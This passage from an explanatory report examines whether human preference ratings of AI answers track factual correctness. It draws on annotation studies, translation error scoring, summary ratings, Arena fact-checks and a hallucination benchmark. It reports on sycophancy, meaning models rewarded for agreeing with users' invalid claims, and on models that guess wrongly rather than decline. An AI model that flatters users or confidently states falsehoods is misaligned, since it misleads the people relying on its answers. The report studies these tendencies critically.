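The 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in data that the regression had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%, so the features probably cover most of what is predictable about these choices. However, GPT-4 judged which responses were "truthful". In 2023 it would have missed some errors, and the same confident prose that swayed the crowdworkers may have skewed its judgments.

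Agreeing with users is not a fault when they are right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They studied HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. A language model judged whether each user claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time.

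The researchers found that in HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The table gives this gap for all claims and for some types of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
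| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

If people cared only about agreement, they would favour it about equally whether the user was right or wrong. If they cared only about accuracy, they would favour agreement with valid claims and disagreement with invalid ones. Preferences in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fall between these extremes. But in Chatbot Arena, voters favoured agreement even more strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid than when it was valid.

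Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often appropriate, which casts doubt on the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their figures narrow Sharma's finding but don't overturn it. The figures are raw gaps, not adjusted for length, tone or anything else, whereas Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness, though only as rated by GPT-4. The main table also has no row for false factual claims, the case that matters most for factual errors. Some of its cells may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the standard error could be about seven points.

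The datasets may differ because the judges had different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter wrote the prompt and probably believes the claim in it. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers played a user and may have been less attached to the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences, along with the mix of people and questions, affect the result.

People may also reward a sympathetic manner without wanting the response to agree with them. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred responses offered more emotional reassurance and used more hedged, indirect language. They were no more likely to accept a questionable premise in the user's question, or to suggest only coping strategies where the user might need to act. This differs from the preference for assertive answers in the Hosking experiment,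 perhaps because people want more tact when they ask about a relationship and more confidence when they ask for information.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how people judge responses to someone else's false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, then chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. The researchers had picked each agreeable response as the best of 4,096 attempts.

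The judges still tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, rated as more likely to be true. The judges had no belief of their own to defend in the conversation, so their mistakes are more likely to come from failing to recognise the falsehood than from wanting to hear it.

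## When do overall ratings agree closely with correctness?

In a series of datasets from the chip company Nvidia, overall ratings follow ratings of correctness almost exactly. These datasets are the strongest evidence against the claim that preference scores neglect facts. Elsewhere, crowdworkers miss most factual errors, and voters often reward length or citations rather than correctness.

### Nvidia's ratings

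*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of about 37,000 responses by one Nvidia model. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, which served as the overall rating, and for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five scales for about 21,000 responses, mostly from stronger models. Nvidia collected both sets of ratings to train language models and reward models. The table shows each quality's correlation with helpfulness.

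| Quality | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, annotators' helpfulness ratings were almost unrelated to how wordy a response was, whereas Search Arena voters clearly favoured longer answers.

The annotators were contractors in the United States, supplied by the data-labelling company Scale AI. For HelpSteer, about 200 people passed preliminary assignments, took a training course and rated 35 sample responses as a final test. Each response was then rated by one person, and reviewers checked every annotation at least twice.

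HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators. At least three of them rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the prompt if even those differed too much. They and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations. They also left out prompts that contained code, because the annotators weren't programmers.

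Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a better predictor of helpfulness in 2024 because nearly all the responses were coherent by then, so differences in correctness had more influence on the ratings. A simpler explanation for most of the rise is that helpfulness scores were more spread out in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27 points instead of 0.98. If correctness had predicted helpfulness with the same typical error as before, the wider spread alone would have raised the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.92.

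### What counted as correct

Under the guidelines for both datasets, a correct response contains no mistakes or invented facts and covers everything the prompt asked for. A response that doesn't attempt the task scores 0, even if it contains nothing false.

In a worked example from the HelpSteer guidelines, the prompt contains a passage about blue light and asks for a two-sentence summary. One response repeats only the passage's first sentence, which states that blue light is naturally present in sunlight. The sentence is true and matches the source, but the example's labels give the response 1 out of 4 for correctness, 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence.

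"Correctness" here therefore includes several errors that Hosking and colleagues counted separately, such as refusal and irrelevance. In their experiment, those two lowered ratings much more than false statements did. The correlation of 0.94 could be mostly due to responses that failed to do the task, and only slightly due to false statements. The HelpSteer2 form had a separate box for "Contains incorrect information", and the correlation between that box and helpfulness would be a better test of whether ratings reflect false statements.

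Nvidia also told its annotators how much correctness should matter. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise preferences for the HelpSteer2 responses. After rating both responses, annotators chose the better one on a six-step scale that didn't allow ties. The guidelines listed the criteria in order of priority, with following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were to search the internet when unsure about a fact, and to choose "much better" if only one answer was correct.

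The annotation guidelines in Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *HelpSteer3-Preference*, define the overall rating as one that takes all the other ratings into account. They also illustrate how to weigh errors with a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong. The other gets both details right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first response, although it has more errors, because the user asked who won.

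Annotators who follow these instructions will produce overall ratings that agree with correctness. This helps developers who want such ratings, but it doesn't show how people rate answers when they choose their own criteria, as the raters in the Hosking experiment did. Rating correctness in the same sitting may also lead annotators to give it more weight in their overall ratings.

### Two judgements or one impression?

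Each annotator rated both helpfulness and correctness, so the high correlation has two possible explanations. Annotators may have checked the response and lowered their overall rating when they found mistakes. Or they may have shown a halo effect, rating responses they liked as both helpful and correct without much checking.

A regression in HelpSteer suggests that the annotators did not rate the qualities very independently. Wang and colleagues found that the four specific qualities together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness had a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, which means it explains 72.7% alone, so the other three added only about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, so it could add this little only if it was also closely correlated with correctness. The figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between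 the two.

The link between clarity and correctness is stronger than one might expect, since a clear, well-organised response can be completely wrong. A halo effect would explain this, but so would a model whose bad responses tended to be both unclear and incorrect. The low correlation for verbosity doesn't count against a halo effect, because raters who give a high verbosity score are describing the response, not praising it.

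The agreement between annotators gives a better idea of how large the effect could be. In the final HelpSteer2 data, agreement was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect (weighted Cohen's kappa). If we treat this as the correlation between two annotators, the average of three ratings should have a correlation of about 0.92 with the average from three other annotators:

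3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

If separate panels of three people had rated helpfulness and correctness, the correlation between the panels' average ratings would be only about 0.92 even if the two qualities were identical. The reported 0.94 is slightly higher, so some of it probably comes from using the same people for both ratings. But individual quirks make up only about 8% of the variance in each average, so on these figures using separate panels would lower the correlation by at most 0.08, to 0.86, which is still close agreement.

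These figures overstate agreement, though, because they cover only the data left after filtering. Before Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines and removed outliers, agreement was only about 0.47 for both helpfulness and correctness. At that level, one person's helpfulness ratings could correlate with another person's correctness ratings at about 0.47 at most. HelpSteer had only one annotator per response. If those annotators agreed no better than this, much of the 0.85 correlation between helpfulness and correctness came from having the same person rate both.

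Filtering can also remove the ratings of annotators who notice an error. Suppose three annotators rate the helpfulness of a response that contains a false date. Two miss the error and give it 4, while the third notices it and gives 1. Two more annotators then rate the response, and one misses the error and gives 4 while the other notices it and gives 1. Filtering keeps the three ratings that agree best, which are the 4s. The final data would record the response as helpful, and probably as correct, although two of the five annotators had found the mistake.

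Using separate panels would remove the halo effect within one person's ratings, but the same confident prose could still fool both panels. An annotator who misses a false date may give the response 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, which is consistent with a high correlation. The correlation could therefore be 0.94 even if annotators missed most false statements, because it compares helpfulness ratings with how correct the response seemed to them. To find out how far helpfulness ratings depend on the truth, researchers would need a third group, made up of experts, to check the facts without seeing the ratings.

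### The reasons annotators wrote down

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also wrote a few sentences to justify each choice. Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify the topics each justification discussed. Correctness or completeness appeared in 61.4% of them, length in 23.6%, stylistic factors in 5.9%, and sycophantic factors, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs, in 1.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance.

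The "stylistic" category covers tone, such as whether a response was friendly, funny or persuasive, but not length or layout, the features Arena adjusts for. Writing quality was a separate topic, which the model identified in 38.0% of justifications. It identified discussion of how informative the responses were in 63.7% of justifications, but of how truthful they were in only 16.0%. Much of the discussion of correctness may therefore have been about missing information rather than false statements.

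For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science prompts needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience in software engineering. Words related to correctness appeared in 49.4% of all annotators' justifications and in 62.4% of those for science and mathematics. Words related to coherence were about as common overall, at 49.5%.

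Such word counts are unreliable. The correctness list includes "information" and "understand", so a comment that one response is easier to understand counts as a comment about correctness. The 2024 paper reports that words from this list appeared in 12.9% of the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications, while the 2025 paper reports 67.7% for the same dataset and list. The two counts must have used different methods, and it isn't clear which is right.

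Even a perfect count would be weak evidence of what caused the choices. Annotators knew that correctness was supposed to matter more than style, and few would write that they had chosen a response because it flattered the user. They also may not know what swayed them. If a confident tone makes a response seem more accurate, an annotator can honestly write that it was more accurate. Most of the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study said they had chosen answers for their correctness, even though they often chose wrong ones.

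Researchers could directly test what affects overall ratings by changing one feature of a response at a time. They could give some annotators a response with a correct date and others the same response with a false one, then compare the overall ratings. A second pair of versions could differ only in tone.

### Experts judging long answers

Subject experts should be better at noticing errors. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, law and history. These experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Some answers were written by people and others by a now-obsolete version of GPT-3. The experts made 260 judgements, justified each in a paragraph, and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, far longer than Hosking's annotators spent on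 a pair.

Xu and colleagues read 50 justifications by the experts and 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier OpenAI project, WebGPT. Factuality came up in 36 of the experts' justifications and 20 of the crowdworkers'. Experts named completeness as a deciding factor in 12 cases and crowdworkers in 6. Crowdworkers decided by conciseness or specific detail more often than experts did. One expert rejected an answer because it claimed that blood thinners break up clots, a mistake that most crowdworkers would probably miss.

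The difference between 36 and 20 is too large to be chance if we treat the justifications as independent, but it may not be due to expertise. The experts and crowdworkers judged different questions and models, and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, which left more room to mention any given quality. Still, the difference is consistent with SciArena, where the researchers who voted penalised citations that didn't support the text.

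Experts mentioned factuality more than any other quality, but their choice most often depended on how easy the answer was to understand. The same was true of the crowdworkers. An expert may therefore notice an error in an answer and still prefer that answer if it is much clearer. Experts also often disagreed about which answer was better. Their agreement was 0.40 in economics and 0.65 in history, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts weighting the same qualities differently, and recommend rating factuality, completeness and clarity separately instead of asking for one overall preference.

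In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024), three experts in each of seven fields compared GPT-4's answers to 698 questions with popular Reddit answers. They highlighted faulty passages, explained what was wrong and chose the answer they preferred overall. They chose GPT-4's answer about 81% of the time.

GPT-4's answers also had better error scores overall, but Sachdeva and colleagues included the preference itself in that score, which gave the preferred answer an advantage. The better score therefore does not necessarily mean that the experts were choosing the more accurate answer. Both kinds of answer scored well on factuality, and they also differed in other ways, such as fluency. The experts' preferences were not very consistent either. On the questions that several experts judged, agreement averaged 0.36, and in physics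 it was 0.01, almost exactly what chance would produce.

The same experts marked the errors and chose the winners, so a halo effect is possible here too. But a highlighted passage with an explanation is much easier to check than a rating of 3 out of 4. A second group of experts could confirm or reject each marked error without knowing which answer the first group preferred, and could look for errors the first group missed.

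### Correctness measured by someone else

In a small test from September 2026, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues compared people's preferences with a measure of correctness that didn't come from the same people. Their paper, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, studies when an assistant should ask the user what an ambiguous question means. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, score each final answer against a reference answer.

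To check these scores, the researchers recruited annotators from their university and kept the results of eight. Each annotator knew what the user had meant and judged 12 pairs of answers, with the option of calling a pair equally good. The annotators chose that option in 39 of the 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 82%), which is more often than chance would predict.

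The annotators' choices followed the measure less closely than one would expect from the Nvidia ratings. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.94 means that they pick the same winner in about 89% of pairs. Agreement of 72% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.64, and the interval around that 72% corresponds to correlations from about 0.3 to 0.8. The 72% is also higher because it leaves out 39 ties. If the annotators had settled those by tossing a coin, they would have agreed with the measure about 63% of the time.

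The gap can't be attributed to people neglecting facts, because some of the 16 disagreements may be GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the test to check whether the model's scores were trustworthy, not the people's preferences. The scores also measure more than factuality, since the model heavily penalises omissions and rewards extra depth.

In another part of the study, the annotators played the user and said whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. They knew what the user meant to ask but did not see the reference answer. A language model playing the same user rejected ten answers that the annotators accepted. The researchers judged that about six of these looked satisfactory but conflicted with the background information given to the annotators. People can therefore be satisfied with an answer that contradicts a text they have just been given.

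## Do model rankings change when errors are counted instead of preferences?

Preference scores can rank models correctly even when voters misjudge many individual answers. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B to 70% of prompts, but careless voters pick the better answer only 60% of the time. A then wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54% of the votes. B has about a one-in-five chance of being ahead after 100 votes but a negligible chance after 10,000, because random mistakes largely cancel out.

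Now suppose a fifth of the voters ignore quality and always pick the longer answer. If each model writes the longer answer half the time, A's share falls to 53% and A still leads. If B's answers are always longer, A's share falls to 43% and B leads. Collecting more votes then only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Errors that voters miss may or may not change model rankings. If voters overlook the same share of every model's errors, the scores move closer together but the order stays the same. The order can change if one model's errors are harder to notice, perhaps because of its confident tone. It can also change if a model has more of a feature that voters reward for its own sake, as they may have done with length and citations on Search Arena. Researchers can test for this by ranking the same systems by overall preference scores and by errors.

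### Scoring a translation by its errors

This comparison has its longest history in machine translation. The field's main method of error annotation, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of two European research projects between 2012 and 2018. In 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues) adapted MQM for the largest study of its kind up to then.

An annotator reads each segment (one or more sentences) beside the source text and highlights up to five errors. The annotator gives each error a category (such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style) and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning, and the neutral rating is for matters of taste.

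| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

In an invented example, the German sentence "Das Museum ist montags geschlossen, der Eintritt kostet 12 Euro" (the museum is closed on Mondays and admission costs 12 euros) is translated as "The museum is closed on Sundays, the admission costs 12 Euro." The wrong day is a major accuracy error, worth 5 points. "The admission costs 12 Euro" is clear but clumsy, a minor error worth 1 point. The comma between two complete sentences adds 0.1. The total is 6.1 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

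A segment's final score is the average over its annotators. If a second annotator agrees with the first but a third misses the wrong day, the segment scores (6.1 + 6.1 + 1.1) / 3, or about 4.4. A reader who knows no German would probably notice only the clumsy English. (The wrong day is an inconsistency error.)

### Ten systems ranked twice

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to news translations from WMT 2020, an annual machine translation conference that ranks competing systems. They chose ten top systems in each of two language directions, counting human translations as systems. Six professional translators per direction marked errors, with three covering each segment. Another six gave each segment a plain rating from 0 to 6.

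The conference had already collected its own ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers and translators rated the English-to-German translations against the source. Crowdworkers rated the Chinese-to-English ones against a human reference translation, without using the Chinese text. The tables give each system's rank by each method.

| English to German | Conference ratings | Professionals' ratings | MQM |
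|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Human-P | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 |

| Chinese to English | Conference ratings | Professionals' ratings | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-A | not rated | 1 | 1 |
| Human-B | 9 | 2 | 2 |
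| VolcTrans | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| WeChat AI | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Tencent | 4 | 5 (tie) | 5 |
| OPPO | 7 | 5 (tie) | 6 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Human translations rose most in the rankings when errors were marked. Human-P rose from tenth to third in English to German, and Human-B rose from last to second in Chinese to English. Linguists had produced Human-P by rewording existing translations as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Some machine systems also moved a long way, with DiDi falling from second to ninth.

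The correlation between the conference's scores and MQM, calculated from the published averages, is 0.52 for English to German and −0.69 for Chinese to English. Much of the disagreement comes from one human translation in each direction. Removing Human-P raises the English to German correlation to 0.73, and removing Human-B raises the Chinese to English correlation to 0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight systems. The conference's raters ordered the German machine translations fairly well but badly undervalued an unusual human one.

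The Chinese-to-English raters also judged Human-B by comparing it with another translator's version, so different but correct wording could look like an error. That can't fully explain Human-B's low rank, because separate crowdworkers who saw the Chinese source still placed it seventh of ten. For English to German, though, crowdworkers in the same test produced nearly the same ranking as the MQM annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The study is often good evidence against particular crowd ratings, but it doesn't show that crowdworkers can never rank systems.

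The MQM ranking depends on the points assigned to each error. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it kept the rankings stable while still separating the systems. They did not measure how much harm each error does. If a major error counted the same as a minor one, the human translations would still take the top places in both directions, and among the German machine translations only adjacent systems would swap places.

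### Professional ratings without error marks

The professionals' plain ratings put the systems in almost the same order as MQM. Only two adjacent systems swapped places in English to German, and two tied in Chinese to English. This suggests the rankings changed mainly because experts were judging with the source text in view, and less because they recorded each error.

The two methods agreed much less on single segments, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. Without ties, that would mean they ordered about three pairs in four the same way. Averaging over more than a thousand segments removed most of this disagreement from the system rankings. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable MQM ranking requires about 950 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English, where the machine systems scored closer together.

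Some annotators were also much stricter than others. In English to German, one gave 23% more error points than average. But each annotator marked all ten systems' translations of the same documents, so a strict annotator raised every system's error score and had little effect on the ranking.

Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still better at separating close systems. Their example is DiDi and Tencent, which were 0.04 points apart in the professionals' ratings but much further apart in MQM. However, the two scales have different spreads. The gap was 29% of the range across the eight machine systems in the ratings and 35% in MQM, so MQM's advantage was modest.

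To follow the scale for the plain ratings, raters had to consider errors, not just their own taste, even if they never marked the errors. The instructions reserved a 6 for a translation with perfect meaning and grammar, and defined a 2 as one that misses significant parts of the source.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether experts need to mark errors. Professional translators judged WMT 2023 news translations in three ways. In ordinary MQM they marked errors in one translation at a time, and in side-by-side MQM they marked errors in two at once. In the third method they only said which of two translations was better, or that the two were about the same. The same three people judged each translation by all three methods.

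The researchers deliberately chose five pairs of systems with similar quality for each language direction. The last row of the table gives the number of pairs with a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
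| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs clearly separated, of 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

All three methods picked the same winner in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, plain choice reversed the order, but the difference it found could easily have been due to chance. Plain choice costs about a third less than MQM. Song and colleagues warn that its many ties could obscure subtle differences, yet it found clear differences in more pairs than either kind of error marking. This doesn't prove it was more accurate, since a consistent bias would also produce clear differences.

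Ordinary MQM was rather inconsistent. When two translations contained the same error, annotators who saw them separately highlighted it the same way only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When annotators saw the translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. In a sample of 50 segments, the researchers also found many accuracy errors that annotators marked when comparing translations side by side but did not mark in ordinary MQM.

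These translators mark errors regularly in their work, and probably look for them whether or not the form requires it. The result supports relying on plain choices by trained experts who can read the source, but is weak evidence about choices by visitors to a website.

### Summaries that people rated without the article

Summaries are harder to rank reliably, because a reader can form an opinion of one without reading the original. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to rate 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles on a scale from 1 to 5. In one condition, the workers saw the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information. In another, they rated the summary without seeing the article.

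The systems' average scores with and without access to the article had a correlation of 0.93, so access made little difference to which systems scored well. A worker who hasn't read the article can't tell whether a summary misreports it, so ratings this similar are unlikely to reflect many inconsistency errors. Scores given with the article also had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length.

Four of the annotators rated about 20 of the same examples both with and without the article. Their scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.19 with other people's scores with the article. Personal taste seems to have affected the scores more than any shared reading of the text.

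Liu and colleagues also used a more objective method. They split a human-written reference summary into single facts, and crowdworkers marked whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. Agreement on these marks was 0.76, compared with 0.22 for the ratings. After an adjustment for length, the fact scores had a correlation of −0.09 with the ratings. With 12 systems, the true correlation could be from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the two methods may still be weakly related.

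They then compared two of those systems with two large language models, including GPT-3.

| System | Rating with the article | Share of reference facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.76 | 26.8% |
| BART | 3.52 | 36.7% |
| BRIO | 3.49 | 42.9% |
| T0 | 3.24 | 29.5% |

GPT-3 had the highest ratings but the lowest fact score. Length can't explain why it was rated above BART, because their summaries were equally long on average. But the fact score counts facts that a summary includes, not false statements, and a good summary can include important facts that the reference writer left out. Workers rated the reference summaries only 2.94, lower than those of any of the four systems. GPT-3's low fact score may mean only that it chose different material from the reference writers. The comparison shows that a ranking can change with the method, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 made more errors.

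### Votes and fact-checks on Arena

Arena has compared the two kinds of chatbot ranking on its own data. In July 2026, it reported checking more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 of its comparisons. Software extracted the claims that a web search could settle, and AI search agents estimated the probability that each was true. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text comparisons were true.

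In each comparison, the answer with the higher average probability wins the fact-check, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. An answer without checkable claims ties with an answer whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. Arena fits one set of Bradley–Terry strengths to the votes and fact-checks together. The factuality weight ranges from 0% (only votes count) to 100% (only fact-checks count), and the combined ranking uses 25% by default.

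Across models, preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena calls them "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Most of the top models in the preference ranking lost points as factuality was given more weight. OpenAI's and xAI's models gained or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. One model each from Meta and Baidu dropped sharply.

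These changes would have affected the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the ranking. According to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report on Arena's August rankings, OpenAI's best text model was 18th by votes, 26 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A few weeks earlier, Arena had found that people generally preferred Anthropic's models but that OpenAI's newest ones were generally more factual.

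Voters may have missed the errors, but they may also have had good reasons to disagree with the fact-check. An answer with nine true claims and one false one averages about 0.9, so it scores below an answer with a single true claim even though it tells the reader much more. A refusal contains no false claims. The weak correlation shows that votes are a poor substitute for fact-checking, but it doesn't show how many voters would have changed their minds if they had seen the results.

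### Models that guess and models that decline

A separate test gives different results about which companies' models are reliable. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, consists of 3,000 open questions that models must answer without tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* defines accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the "hallucination rate" as the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

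The table compares this rate with the text rankings that IT之家 reported for the last full week of November 2026. The rates for the Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' results page, and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 also comes from the firm's tests that autumn.

| Model | Arena text rank | Arena score | Wrong guesses, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
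|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1527 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1520 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1507 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in the top ten | not listed | 59% |

The two models at the top of the ranking guess far less than the other two, the opposite of what one would expect if voters simply rewarded confident guessing. But four models are too few to show a trend, especially when both of the models that guess less come from Google. The settings also differ slightly, since Arena's Opus 5.5 ran at high effort and the tested version at maximum.

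A high rate also doesn't mean that a model gets more questions wrong. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five has a rate of 100%. A model that answers 50 correctly, guesses wrongly on five and declines 45 has a rate of 10%, even though it gives the same number of false answers. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, but only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy among all the models tested.

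A high hallucination rate can still mean many errors when the questions are hard. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures imply that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined only 6%. They are not directly comparable with the November results, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some questions and revised others in October.

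Ranking the models by accuracy gives yet another order. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, was eighth on Arena with 1502 points, 25 behind first-place Gemini 4 Carbon. That gap is small, since Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 54 of every 100 decisive votes between them.

OpenAI's models did better than Google's in Arena's fact-checks in July but worse on AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate in the autumn. Newer models may account for some of the difference, but the tests also measure different things. Arena checks claims in answers to whatever visitors ask, and many of those claims are easy to get right. AA-Omniscience uses hard questions and measures what a model does when it can't answer correctly. A ranking by factual errors therefore depends on which test is given more weight.

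### Benchmarks that predict preferences

Some evidence suggests that models rank in much the same order by human preference as by correctness. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared human preferences with scores on 160 standard benchmarks, most of which have known correct answers. The study used four versions of Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model from 2023, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. More than 2,100 paid annotators compared the models' replies with those of GPT-3.5 in about 13,000 conversations.

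Most of the benchmarks, including the factual knowledge tests Natural Questions and TriviaQA, correlated strongly and positively with human preferences. But preferences on open question answering did not correlate with most benchmarks, and preferences on safety prompts and on prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful replies correlated negatively with them.

The study covers many conversations but only four models, which come from one family and differ mainly in size. If larger versions know more facts and also write more clearly, knowledge and preference scores will rise together even if no annotator checks the facts. The positive correlations show that preferences can detect a general improvement from a small model to a large one, but they don't show what the annotators were responding to.

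The size of the quality gap between models may explain why the evidence seems to conflict. A much stronger model is usually better at most things, so almost any reasonable measure will rank it first. Leading models are close in overall quality but differ in how long their answers are, what tone they use and how readily they guess, so their order depends more on what the judges reward. The top translation systems that Freitag and colleagues compared were close in this way, as are the models at the top of Arena's ranking.

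### Two votes out of 57,477

When scores are close, a few votes can also change the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another.

The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that in both votes, one of these two versions had lost to a much weaker model. Such upsets have a lot of influence in the Bradley–Terry model, because a vote pulls on a model's strength in proportion to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win pulls its strength up by 0.1 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.9, so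 one surprising loss cancels nine expected wins.

Huang and colleagues looked for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. MT-bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully written prompts, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 judgements. The researchers credit the experts and the prompts, though wider gaps between the models would have the same effect.

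A fragile first place means that voters like the two leading models about equally. If they do prefer one, collecting more votes will increase the number someone would have to remove to change the result. But a biased ranking can also be very robust. In the invented example with 10,000 votes, where some voters always chose the longer answer, B leads by 5,680 votes to 4,320. Someone would have to remove more than 1,300 of B's votes to put A ahead, even though A gives the better answer to most prompts.

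## What happens to errors when models are trained on preference scores?

RLHF uses preference scores to change what a model writes, not just to rank finished models. If the scores slightly favour answers that contain a certain error, training can make that error much more common, while a slight penalty can make it much rarer.

### How training enlarges a small preference

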